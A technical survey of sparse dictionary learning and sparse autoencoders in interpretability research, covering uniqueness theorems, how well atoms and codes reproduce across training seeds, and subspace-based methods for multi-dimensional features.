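Sparsity can make features easier to identify. Suppose five features are arranged as a pentagon in a plane. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on five rays, and we can read the directions off a plot. If two are active at a time, almost every point in the plane could come from any of three pairs of features, so even someone who knows the five directions can't tell which pair produced it.

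### Coherence and restricted isometry

Suppose we know the dictionary and want to find the code. The code is unique if no two codes with at most k non-zero entries produce the same activation. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) calls this the spark condition. Two such codes differ in at most 2k entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of 2k atoms is linearly independent. The activations must therefore have at least 2k dimensions, but the number of atoms can be much larger. A random dictionary of m atoms in N dimensions satisfies the condition with very high probability if N is at least C·k·log(m/k), where C is a constant.

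In a dictionary with the atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), the coherence (the largest absolute cosine between two atoms) is 0.8. Any two of these atoms are linearly independent, so codes with one active atom are unique. Codes with up to two active atoms are not unique, because the point (0.6, 0.8) has the codes (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0).

The restricted isometry property is a graded version of the spark condition. It requires that

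(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k non-zero entries and some δ below 1. Small sets of atoms must therefore nearly preserve lengths, as perpendicular atoms would. For two atoms with cosine c, the smallest possible δ is |c|, so the example has δ = 0.8 when k = 1. For all three atoms together the property fails, because z = (0.6, 0.8, −1) isn't zero but Dz is.

Coherence is much easier to compute than δ. If it equals μ, then δ for sets of 2k atoms is at most (2k − 1)μ, so codes are unique whenever (2k − 1)μ is below 1. But this test is too crude for SAEs. The survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives a lower bound on coherence, the Welch bound:

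μ ≥ √((m − N) / (N(m − 1)))

For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the lower bound on coherence is 0.033. Even the best possible dictionary of that size passes the coherence test only up to k = 15 active atoms, and SAEs of that size often use 40. Checking restricted isometry directly would mean examining about 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 atoms.

Opposite atoms have a coherence of 1, and toy networks do store features in opposite directions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features in two dimensions, where the second and third point in opposite directions. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns the code (0.5, 0.2, 0). In this code, the second feature is weaker than the first, though it was actually the strongest, and the third is absent. No encoder could reliably do better, because the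 two opposing features have partly cancelled. Cui and colleagues prove that their SAE has a unique and correct solution in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two features are almost never active together.

### Recovering the dictionary as well

An interpretability researcher knows neither D nor z, but Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that the data can determine both, up to the order and scale of the atoms. Their theorem requires both the true and the recovered dictionary to satisfy the spark condition. It also requires that every input use exactly k atoms, that every set of k atoms occur at least k + 1 times, and that the codes have no coincidental linear dependencies.

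Hillar and Sommer removed all conditions on the recovered solution except those on its size and sparsity. If the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the true codes are varied enough, then *any* dictionary with m atoms that reproduces the data with k-sparse codes has the same atoms, whichever algorithm found it.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see for k = 2. All inputs that use atoms 1 and 2 lie in one plane. A rival dictionary has only finitely many pairs of atoms, so if the plane contains enough inputs, two that point in different directions must be combinations of the same rival pair. That pair then spans the same plane. Similarly, another rival pair spans the plane of atoms 1 and 3. The two planes intersect in the line of atom 1, so the rival dictionary must contain an atom on that line.

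This argument needs data from every combination of k atoms. For randomly drawn codes, (k + 1) samples from each combination are enough. With 4,096 atoms and k = 40, that is about 10⁹⁸ samples, while a typical SAE of this size trains on a few hundred million. That many samples are sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer are enough under stronger assumptions. For dictionaries without superposition, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results for random codes in which roughly r log r samples are enough for r atoms, if k is at most of the order of √r. The paper also criticises a non-degeneracy condition in earlier work because it "basically means that uniqueness is assumed from the start".

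In *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) extended the theory to noisy data. They showed that some or all of a dictionary's atoms are recoverable even if the spark condition fails, the researcher overestimates the dictionary's size, or the number of combinations in the data grows only polynomially.

### When the units are subspaces

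If some features need several dimensions, we can group the columns of D into blocks and assume that only a few blocks are active at a time. Kong and Lucey (2015), in *On the Uniqueness of Group Sparse Coding*, prove the corresponding theorem for K blocks of α columns each, of which at most s are active. Suppose the true dictionary A satisfies restricted isometry for sets of 2s blocks, and a second dictionary B can reproduce every combination of s blocks of A with s of its own blocks. Then

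A = B(P ⊗ I)Λ

where P ⊗ I reorders whole blocks and Λ applies an invertible α × α matrix within each block. These are the same indeterminacies as in ISA.

For s = 1, the proof is short. Two vectors from the same block of A add up to another vector in that block, which must also be represented by a single block of B. If the two vectors needed different blocks of B, their sum would need both. So each block of A corresponds to one block of B.

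The theorem doesn't require independence or a total dimension of at most N, so it covers multi-dimensional features in superposition. But it assumes that all blocks have the same size, so it doesn't cover a dictionary that contains both a weekday plane and a one-dimensional feature.

If a block has more atoms than its subspace has dimensions, the subspace can be unique even though the coefficients aren't. *Block-Sparse Recovery via Convex Optimization* (2011) gives the exact condition under which we can tell, for a known dictionary, which subspaces are active and what each contributes. With k active blocks, contributions from any 2k subspaces must add up to zero only when each contribution is zero, so any two subspaces may meet only at the origin. The basis within a block is arbitrary, as *Robust Recovery of Signals From a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2008) also shows.

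Blocks also reduce the number of combinations that the data have to cover, as *Blind Compressed Sensing Over a Structured Union of Subspaces* (2011) points out. There are about 3 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose 40 of 4,096 atoms, but only about 6 × 10⁴⁷ ways to choose 20 of 2,048 planes.

### Stable atoms with unstable codes

SAEs are approximate dictionary learners, so the classical theorems don't apply to them directly. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues ask when two training runs of the same SAE must nearly agree on the dictionary and the codes, up to the order and signs of the atoms.

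Their first theorem shows that agreement on the dictionary isn't enough. It constructs a dictionary for which every continuous k-sparse encoder has a rival that reconstructs the data equally well but uses different atoms on some inputs. The construction puts four atoms in one plane:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (1, κ)/√(1 + κ²), (κ, 1)/√(1 + κ²)

where κ lies between 0 and 1. For κ = 0.5, the point (1, 1) is the sum of the first two atoms. It is also 0.745 times the sum of the last two. Both codes are exact and use two atoms, so neither reconstruction error nor a limit of two active atoms favours one over the other. Two runs could learn the same four atoms and still disagree about which concepts the input contains.

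The rival encoder in the proof may use negative coefficients. For example, the point (1, 0) needs coefficients of 1.49 and −0.75 on the last two atoms. Ordinary TopK SAEs don't allow negative coefficients, which removes some of the ambiguity but not that at (1, 1). A penalty on the sum of the coefficients would also favour the second code for (1, 1), since its coefficients add up to 1.49 instead of 2.

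The second theorem gives conditions under which two SAEs must nearly agree on both atoms and codes. The main one is an approximate restricted isometry property. It requires restricted isometry only for sets of atoms that two actual inputs use between them, not for every possible set. The other conditions are:

- **Rich combinations.** For every atom, there are two inputs whose active atoms have only that atom in common. Any two atoms also occur in separate inputs that share no active atoms.
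- **Low error.** Both SAEs reconstruct every input to within a small tolerance ε.
- **Varied strengths.** For each observed set of active atoms, the coefficients have a positive density over some k-dimensional region.
- **Bounded data and optimal coefficients.** The activations have limited length, and the coefficients are the best possible ones for the chosen atoms.

The proof resembles the classical one. If both SAEs have low error, each subspace spanned by a set of active atoms in one run must nearly coincide with a subspace spanned by active atoms in the other. Two subspaces that share a single atom in the first run then correspond to two that share a single atom in the second, so the atoms can be matched one by one. The remaining differences between matched atoms shrink to zero as the error does.

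The condition on varied strengths was originally weaker. When Nelson and colleagues formalised the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language, they found that the proof needed varied inputs that share a set of active atoms in *both* SAEs, so they strengthened the condition and repaired the proof. They consider violations pathological, but features that are either absent or present with one fixed strength would violate the condition, because their codes form a finite set of points.

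The tolerance is a greater problem for real SAEs. The theorem requires ε to be at most

ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)),  α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

where ζ measures how varied the coefficients are and can't exceed the length of a code. For k = 40 and activations of length one, this allows an error of roughly 0.01 at most, even if δ is zero. Nelson and colleagues measured mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18 on a language model, which correspond to a typical error of about 0.4. So the theorem shows which properties can make an SAE identifiable, but doesn't guarantee that a trained one is.

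### Three changes to the standard SAE

Nelson and colleagues modified the TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, including negative ones, so the dictionary doesn't need separate atoms for opposite directions. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds a penalty that pushes atoms used together towards right angles. iSAE-ME also replaces the nearly linear encoder with one that refines the code in five steps.

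They trained several SAEs of each kind with different random seeds and matched their atoms by cosine similarity. They then measured the overlap between two matched codes as the number of atoms active in both divided by the number active in either. With 40 active atoms per code, an overlap of 0.40 means about 23 are shared, and 0.63 means about 31. All the SAEs had 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions. The synthetic data came from a known dictionary of random directions with no noise, and the real activations came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model.

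| SAE | Code overlap, synthetic | Code overlap, Pythia | Code overlap, DINOv2 | Mean cosine of matched atoms, Pythia | Squared error, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.113 | 0.398 | 0.519 | 0.813 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.487 | 0.631 | 0.524 | 0.873 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.487 | 0.526 | 0.585 | 0.858 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.997 | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.797 | 0.148 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes makes the codes almost perfectly repeatable. Part of the improvement comes from the test's design, because half of the true coefficients are negative and TopK can't represent them with 4,096 atoms. The encoder clearly matters too. AbsTopK learns atoms with a mean cosine of 0.935 between runs, yet its codes overlap by only 0.487. When Nelson and colleagues kept those dictionaries but computed the codes with orthogonal matching pursuit, a standard algorithm that selects atoms one at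 a time, the overlap rose to 0.914.

On Pythia, the order changes. AbsTopK has the highest overlap, and the additional penalty lowers it. The most expressive encoder reconstructs the activations best but is the least reproducible, slightly behind plain TopK. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle, because a more flexible encoder may have more poor solutions where training can stop. The activations may also have no sparse dictionary as clear-cut as the synthetic one. Matching pursuit doesn't help here either, since it gives an overlap of only 0.398 when used with the AbsTopK dictionaries.

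We can't tell from the measured penalty whether the approximate isometry condition holds, because the penalty is the average squared deviation of certain eigenvalues from 1, while the theorem requires a bound on the largest deviation. With 80 atoms, a linearly dependent set violates the condition but might add little more than 1/80 to the average. On Pythia, the penalty is 0.114 for the iSAE and 0.183 for TopK, compared with about 0.10 for random directions.

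Greater repeatability also brought little practical benefit in this experiment. In a test of how well single atoms or small groups of them predict known concepts, all four versions had an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909.

### What a dictionary of the wrong size finds

The classical theorems compare dictionaries with the same number of atoms, but nobody knows how many features a language model has. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) let that number vary. They assume that a true dictionary of M atoms reproduces every representation exactly, using at most K atoms at a time with nonnegative coefficients. They also assume the lower bound in the restricted isometry inequality, and that every combination of K atoms occurs with sufficiently varied coefficients.

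Under these assumptions, any other dictionary that reproduces all the representations with at most K active atoms per input must have more than M atoms. No dictionary, whatever its size, can reproduce them all with fewer than K active atoms per input, and one with fewer than M atoms must use at least 2K for some inputs. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary that has the word "sidewalktree" but no separate word for "tree". Describing a tree without a sidewalk then takes a second word, such as "nosidewalk". Using "sidewalktree" saves words only if trees and sidewalks always appear together.

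Their second theorem, the recovery principle, concerns dictionaries that are too small and only approximate the data. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all but the m most common atoms. A dictionary with m atoms, the right sparsity and an error within a constant factor of the optimum recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C doesn't depend on m or M. Larger dictionaries should therefore keep the common atoms of smaller ones and add rarer ones. The theorem requires that any two atoms sometimes occur apart, since nothing in the data could separate them otherwise.

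The guarantee is numerically weak. If pᵢ is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, so the theorem covers about the first √(m/C) atoms. For m = 4,096, that is about 64/√C atoms. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recover a much larger proportion of the atoms in simulations.

A third theorem allows a parent feature that is active whenever one of its children is. In this case the directions aren't unique, because for any λ ≥ 0

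z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + λz_c)a_p + z_c(a_c − λa_p)

where p stands for the parent and c for the child. If the two directions are perpendicular and λ = 1, the child's direction turns by 45 degrees. But both coefficients are non-zero on exactly the same inputs as before. The theorem therefore guarantees that a large enough dictionary recovers *when* each common parent and child is active, not the direction that represents it.

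### Testing the recovery principle

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two models that turn a whole text into one vector, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They counted two atoms as a match if their cosine was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to 46 degrees. This threshold is loose, but unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions almost never come that close.

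In the 4,096-atom SAEs, 72.6% of atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. When Peng and colleagues compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common atoms were more likely to persist, as the principle predicts. Only 58.7% of atoms persisted when the 4,096-atom Gemini SAE was trained with 128 active atoms instead of 32.

They then compared SAEs with 16,384 atoms trained on different text collections, such as one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched across pairs of collections, compared with at most 15% of principal components. PCA is a weak baseline because its axes can rotate freely when two variances are nearly equal.

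Retraining the Gemini SAEs with another seed gives a better standard of comparison:

| Atoms | Matched after retraining with another seed | Persist in all larger SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 atoms, changing only the seed leaves almost half of the atoms unmatched. Much of the disagreement between SAEs that differ in size or training text may therefore not be due to those differences.

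Peng and colleagues explain many unstable atoms as "molecules", or mixtures of true atoms that a small dictionary doesn't have room to represent separately. One atom in their 4,096-atom Gemini SAE responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. They could approximate it by combining separate atoms from the largest SAE.

Molecules could also explain feature splitting, in which narrower features in a larger SAE replace a broad feature in a smaller one. With one atom for pets, an SAE learns a general direction. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", and no atom is active for all pets. With three, the general feature can return. Peng and colleagues observed this pattern for words beginning with "a". The general feature became harder to find as the SAE grew and then recovered. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active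 atoms as the largest, so the strict limit on active atoms may have caused most of the splitting.

### Two explanations of instability

| | Nelson and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | One per token, from inside Pythia-160M | One per text, from two embedding models |
| TopK SAEs with 4,096 atoms and different seeds | Mean cosine of matched atoms 0.81, code overlap 0.40 | 87% of atoms match at a cosine of 0.7 or more |
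| Main cause of instability | Overlapping atoms, limited encoders and poor optimisation | Too few atoms or too few active ones |
| Proposed remedy | Change the SAE and its training | Train larger SAEs with suitable sparsity |

The measurements are compatible, since atoms can match well while the codes that use them don't. But if instability mainly affects rare atoms, it should have a limited effect on the codes, because rare atoms seldom appear in them. An overlap of 0.40 on Pythia suggests that common atoms are unstable too, or that runs with similar atoms use them differently. Measuring code overlap separately for common and rare atoms in the same SAEs would help distinguish these possibilities.

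Larger dictionaries may not solve the problem either. In the seed comparison, the number of matched atoms rises from 470 to 17,856 as the SAE grows, but the number of unmatched atoms rises proportionally faster, from 42 to 14,912. The larger SAE therefore gives researchers a longer list of reliable features, but an atom picked from it at random is less likely to reappear with a different seed.

### If the data have no sparse dictionary

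All these theorems assume that some sparse dictionary reproduces the data exactly or almost exactly, and prove only that this dictionary is unique. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that one could even take the strength of their uniqueness theorem as evidence against the assumption that such a dictionary exists.

Training produces a dictionary even when the data have no true one. For example, if the data come from a Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, we can rotate the best dictionary by any angle without changing its reconstruction error, so infinitely many dictionaries are equally good.

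Even a repeatable atom may be a product of the training objective. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that the best dictionary must satisfy whatever process generated the data. For SAEs that penalise the sum of the coefficients, he shows that no optimal feature is active only when another is. An optimal SAE of this kind can't have a "dog" feature that is active only when "animal" is, even if the network stores the two separately. If both have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, using separate atoms gives a penalty of 2, while using a single atom for their sum gives √2, so every run may return the same combined atom.

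Dorrell also shows that with enough atoms, this objective assigns a separate atom to each direction in which data occur. Splitting then has no natural end point, whereas in the theory of Peng and colleagues it stops at the true atoms. Their objective limits only the number of active atoms, so it adds no penalty for using "animal" and "dog" together. Whether a larger SAE approaches a fixed set of features may therefore depend on its measure of sparsity.

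Features that fill a plane violate the conditions in another way. The coherence of n atoms in one plane is at least cos(180°/n), which is 0.5 for three atoms and 0.90 for seven. Any three of them are also linearly dependent, so the spark condition fails for every k above 1. The approximate condition of Nelson and colleagues can still hold if each input uses only one atom from the plane, as might happen if the weekdays are seven separate states. If inputs that lie between two atoms use both, two inputs can together involve three or four atoms from the plane, and the condition fails.

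Using fewer atoms doesn't help. Two perpendicular atoms with signed coefficients can cover the whole plane with zero coherence, but almost every point in the plane needs both. This violates the requirement that each atom also appear without the other, and any rotation of the pair works equally well. The block-sparse theorem avoids both problems by treating the plane as a single unit, but a standard SAE has no such units.

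## What does a sparse autoencoder do with a feature of several dimensions?

If a standard SAE can use only one atom at a time for a feature that fills a plane, it needs different atoms for different parts of the plane. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how quickly the number of atoms grows and propose an SAE whose units are subspaces.

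### How many atoms a plane needs

Suppose a feature takes values at distance t from the origin in a d-dimensional subspace, and at most k atoms can be active. If k is at least d, then d atoms reproduce every value exactly. If k is smaller, the number N of atoms that brings every value within a distance ε satisfies

N ≥ C · (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C doesn't depend on ε. The proof compares areas. The span of k atoms comes within ε of only a thin band on the sphere of radius t, and the band's area is at most proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). There are at most kNᵏ possible sets of active atoms, so their bands can cover the feature only if Nᵏ(ε/t)^(d−k) exceeds some constant.

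For a plane with one active atom, N therefore grows in proportion to t/ε. The exact number comes from spacing the N lines evenly, which is the best choice. The worst point then lies halfway between two neighboring lines, t·sin(90°/N) from each. An error of 10% of the radius requires 16 atoms, and an error of 1% requires 158. If coefficients can't be negative, each atom covers a ray instead of a line, and the numbers rise to 32 and 315. In three dimensions with one active atom, reducing the error tenfold raises the bound a hundredfold.

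The theorem assumes that the feature covers a continuous range of directions. If the weekdays are seven separate states, seven atoms reproduce them exactly, so reducing the error never requires more than seven. Dalili and Mahdavi also extend the bound to inputs with several active features, where k is the total number of active atoms. So the bound doesn't imply that an SAE with 64 active atoms must split a plane, although it may imply this if many active features have to share those 64 atoms.

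Dalili and Mahdavi observed this competition in synthetic data, where each activation combined four of 256 features with up to 16 dimensions each. In a TopK SAE with 64 active atoms, a 16-dimensional feature was spread over 32 atoms on average. With 32 active atoms, the average rose to 647, and the SAE explained 47% of the variance within the feature's subspace, down from 93%. Four-dimensional features used about eight atoms in both cases. Even one-dimensional features used two, probably because a non-negative code needs separate atoms for opposite directions.

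### Why an ℓ1 penalty rewards extra directions

Some SAEs add an ℓ1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, instead of fixing the number of active atoms. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this penalty rewards extra directions even if the dictionary already contains a basis for the feature subspace.

Suppose the inputs are spread uniformly over the sphere of radius t, and the basis atoms are perpendicular. The best code shrinks every coefficient by λ (or to zero, if it is smaller than λ), so when all coefficients are non-zero, an error of ±λ remains along each basis atom. A new atom lowers the loss if its inner product with this error exceeds λ. Let the new atom be a unit vector with basis coordinates c₁, …, c_d. For inputs whose coordinates have the same signs, the inner product is

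λ(|c₁| + … + |c_d|)

This is greater than λ unless the new atom coincides with a basis atom or its opposite. A new atom in any other direction in the subspace therefore lowers the average loss, provided λ is below t/√d. Duplicates are unstable too, because if the dictionary contains two copies of a basis atom, turning one of them by an arbitrarily small angle lowers the loss.

In the plane, using more atoms always lowers the penalty, but the gain soon becomes small. To reproduce points on a circle of radius one exactly, two perpendicular atoms need coefficients whose absolute values add up to 1.27 on average. The average is 1.05 with four evenly spaced atoms and 1.01 with eight.

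This result doesn't cover TopK SAEs, which limit how many coefficients are non-zero but not how large they are. If a TopK SAE can use two signed atoms for the plane, a third direction doesn't improve the reconstruction. It helps only if using one specialised atom instead of two frees a place for another feature.

### Learning whole subspaces

The subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) divides its atoms into groups of r. Group g computes r coefficients, z_g = E_g x, and the SAE keeps only the s groups whose coefficient vectors are longest. It then reconstructs x as the sum of the terms D_g z_g. Because the selection depends only on length, it doesn't favour any axes inside a group. Training minimises

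‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_g ‖D_g E_g‖_*

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This rank penalty makes every additional dimension costly, so a group can in principle use fewer than r dimensions.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that this objective recovers a single feature spread uniformly over a sphere in its d-dimensional subspace. The theorem requires one active group, r ≥ d, and a λ between zero and t²/d. Every optimal solution then sends almost all inputs to the same group, and D_g E_g spans exactly the feature subspace. The penalty rules out splitting the feature between two groups, because any part of the sphere with positive probability varies in all d directions and both groups would be penalized for representing it. With λ = 0, two groups could span the same subspace and divide the inputs between them without increasing the objective. The theorem doesn't cover several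 features at once or show that training reaches the optimum.

Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three standard SAEs on GPT-2. All four had 24,576 atoms and about 120 active coefficients, which in SASA formed 20 groups of six.

| Measure | SASA | Best standard SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction quality retained | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Absorption, first letters of words | 11.3% | 21.7% |
| Absorption, concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
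| Accuracy in identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption occurs when the atoms that usually represent a feature are weak or inactive on some inputs because other atoms represent it there. The concept families are sets such as weekdays and colours. A classifier had to identify the member mentioned in the text, such as a particular weekday, using either one SASA group or up to six ordinary atoms.

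The improvement comes with worse reconstruction. When Dalili and Mahdavi replaced GPT-2's activations with reconstructions, the model's prediction quality fell by 1.3% with SASA, compared with 0.3 to 0.4% with the standard SAEs. Part of the improvement on concept families may come from counting each SASA group as one unit, which gave SASA only 4,096 units that could absorb a feature, while the others had 24,576.

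On Mistral-7B, SASA reduced first-letter absorption from 66.1% to 25.9% and retained slightly more prediction quality than a published SAE, 95.1% against 94.1%. But the two differed in size, training data and number of active coefficients, so the grouping may not explain all of the improvement. SASA split the information about months across several groups. Eight groups responded selectively to month names, although two of them accounted for 67% of the activity. In the strongest group, the averages for each month formed a complete ring in calendar order.

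### Shattering, capture and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues ask when a standard SAE can represent a whole manifold, a smooth curved shape such as a ring, with a few atoms. Let k now be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the manifold, which is two for a ring and three for a helix. An SAE captures the manifold at precision ε if there is one fixed set S of at most k atoms for which

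‖x − Σ_{i∈S} zᵢ(x)dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

for every point x on the manifold. The same few atoms must therefore be sufficient everywhere.

Their subspace recovery theorem applies when the dictionary contains k atoms that span the manifold's subspace, the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1), and the SAE reconstructs the manifold accurately. An idealised sparse coding algorithm that uses this dictionary then captures the manifold with an error of the same order as the SAE's. For a ring, k is 2 and the coherence must be below 1/3, so all atoms must be at least about 71 degrees apart, counting opposite directions as the same. Three atoms in one plane always have a coherence of at least 1/2, so even one extra atom in the ring's plane violates the condition.

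The theorem assumes that the right atoms exist and doesn't show that training finds them. It also replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which allows negative coefficients. An ordinary SAE's coefficients can't be negative, so it needs more than two atoms for a ring centred on zero and can't capture the ring in this sense.

An SAE that doesn't capture a manifold may instead tile it, with each atom responding to only part of the shape. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, different atoms cover different regions and rarely fire together. In dilution, several redundant atoms fire in each region, and the sets of active atoms overlap, but no set of k atoms is enough for the whole manifold.

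To see how the number of active atoms affects this, they created 48 manifolds of eight types, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments. They embedded the manifolds in 128 dimensions and made each data point by adding points from four of them. They then trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms, with between 3 and 25 active for each data point. With few active atoms, the SAEs shattered the manifolds. With more, compact groups of atoms spanned the manifolds, and with too many, the representation became diluted.

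The best number of atoms isn't entirely clear. Bhalla and colleagues report that capture peaks near four active atoms, but their analysis of which atoms fire together shows the clearest groups at about 8 to 16. Four manifolds from this collection need 10.5 dimensions on average, and four atoms can't span that many, so 8 to 16 fits the definition of capture better.

They also trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and found mostly dilution. As they added atoms, the share of each manifold's variance that the atoms explained levelled off only when the number of atoms was well above the manifold's dimension. For calendar years, some atoms responded to the last digit, and so fired on every tenth year, while others responded to particular decades. For weekdays, different atoms dominated around different days, and the boundaries between them depended on the SAE's design.

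The atoms' directions matched only weakly between these SAEs. The codes matched much better when the comparison used only inputs from one manifold. This supports the paper's view that different atoms can represent the same geometry, but some agreement between codes is inevitable, because any two SAEs that reconstruct a ring accurately must both preserve the positions of its points in their codes.

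### Finding groups from atoms that fire together

If atoms tile a manifold, a researcher might recover the whole by grouping them after training. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms with similar directions, but this can fail even when the SAE captures a plane perfectly, because the two atoms that span it may be perpendicular. Bhalla and colleagues group atoms by when they fire instead. They set sᵢ to 1 if atom i is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit an Ising model, which physicists originally developed to describe magnets:

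p(s) ∝ exp(Σ_{i<j} Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ)

The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes the dependence between atoms i and j after accounting for all the others, which helps to separate atoms that interact directly from atoms that fire together only because of a third. Capture should produce positive couplings within a group, shattering should produce negative ones, and dilution should produce a mixture. An algorithm then finds groups of strongly coupled atoms, whatever the sign, and the researchers check whether each group's activity is low-dimensional.

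In the synthetic benchmark, the groups matched the true manifolds and reproduced their shapes. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine atoms, three each for colours, weekdays and temperatures. The clearest groups came from Ising couplings and from the probability that one atom fires when another does, while similarity of direction and ordinary correlation failed. Applied to a whole SAE, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one that seems to represent uncertainty in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call grouping atoms after training unreliable, because many atoms respond to several things.

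The couplings have their own identifiability problem. If exactly k of m atoms are active for every input, the sum of all the sᵢ is always M = 2k − m. For any numbers aᵢ, we can replace Jᵢⱼ with Jᵢⱼ + aᵢ + aⱼ and hᵢ with hᵢ − Maᵢ without changing any probability. We could make every coupling positive this way, so for TopK codes the signs alone can't distinguish capture from shattering. A penalty on the couplings may select one solution, but that choice comes from the fitting method. The problem is less severe for the Llama SAE that was searched for groups, because it is a BatchTopK SAE and fixes the number of active atoms only on average over a batch.

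### The number, size and rank of the groups

Methods that learn subspaces directly don't need this second step, and because their units are subspaces, the choice of axes inside them no longer matters. But the researcher has to choose the number and size of the groups, and these choices affect what the method finds. Dalili and Mahdavi varied the group size on GPT-2 while keeping 12,288 atoms and 120 active coefficients:

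| Atoms per group | Prediction quality retained | Absorption, concept families | Accuracy in identifying the family member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.0% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 98.8% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 98.4% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

(The accuracy here is higher than in the earlier comparison because the classifier could use up to 24 atoms.)

None of the three measures identifies a correct group size. Absorption is best with groups of eight, reconstruction with groups of two, and the classifier with groups of four or six. But with 240 active coefficients, absorption is lowest for groups of six, at 36.6%, and rises to 50.5% for groups of eight.

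Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, had the same problem with block-sparse featurizers (BSFs), which also select whole groups of directions by their length. They trained three versions on DINOv3, an image model. Reconstruction kept improving as they added groups, active groups or dimensions per group, so they couldn't use it to determine the right group size. Instead, they estimated how many bits are needed to describe an activation, including which groups are active, their coefficients, the remaining error and the dictionary. One version gave the shortest description with two to four dimensions per group, another with one to three, and the third tolerated larger groups. The minima were shallow, and they consider only the general advantage of moderate-sized groups reliable.

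Giving each group plenty of dimensions and measuring how many it uses doesn't settle the question either. With 16 dimensions per group, the stable rank suggested that the average group used about three, while the effective rank suggested about ten for two of the three versions. The stable rank compares all the directions with the strongest one, so it gives less weight to weak directions. SASA's rank penalty has a similar limitation. In a synthetic test, it reduced the effective rank of groups that represented one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far above the true value of one.

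An average size can also be wrong for a particular feature. In InceptionV1, an older image classifier, Fel and colleagues found a 16-dimensional group that represents the orientation of curves. Its three strongest components go around a circle once, twice and three times as the curve turns through 360 degrees. Each component needs its own plane, so together they need six dimensions, and a three-dimensional group would leave some of those dimensions out.

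Groups that are too large can merge features. One six-dimensional SASA group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, whereas Engels and colleagues found separate clusters for days, months and years. A researcher could interpret the SASA group as one feature for time or as several features that share a group. The selection rule depends only on the length of the group's coefficient vector, so it can't distinguish between the two.

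### Do learned groups return with another seed?

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested this directly on synthetic data. They created 64 straight features and 64 curved ones in 128 dimensions, with four active at a time, and trained ten BSFs that differed only in the random seed. The settings were generous because each BSF had 256 three-dimensional groups, twice the number of features, and selected exactly four groups at a time, matching the number of active features.

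The model almost always recovered line segments, spheres, helices and tori, each in a single group. It recovered other shapes this way in some runs, but in others it split them between two groups or didn't recover them at all. Every feature fitted into a single group in at least one of the ten runs, so the model could represent all of them correctly, but training didn't always produce that result. When the model split a feature, the two groups usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of it, and a researcher with only one run could mistake them for two features.

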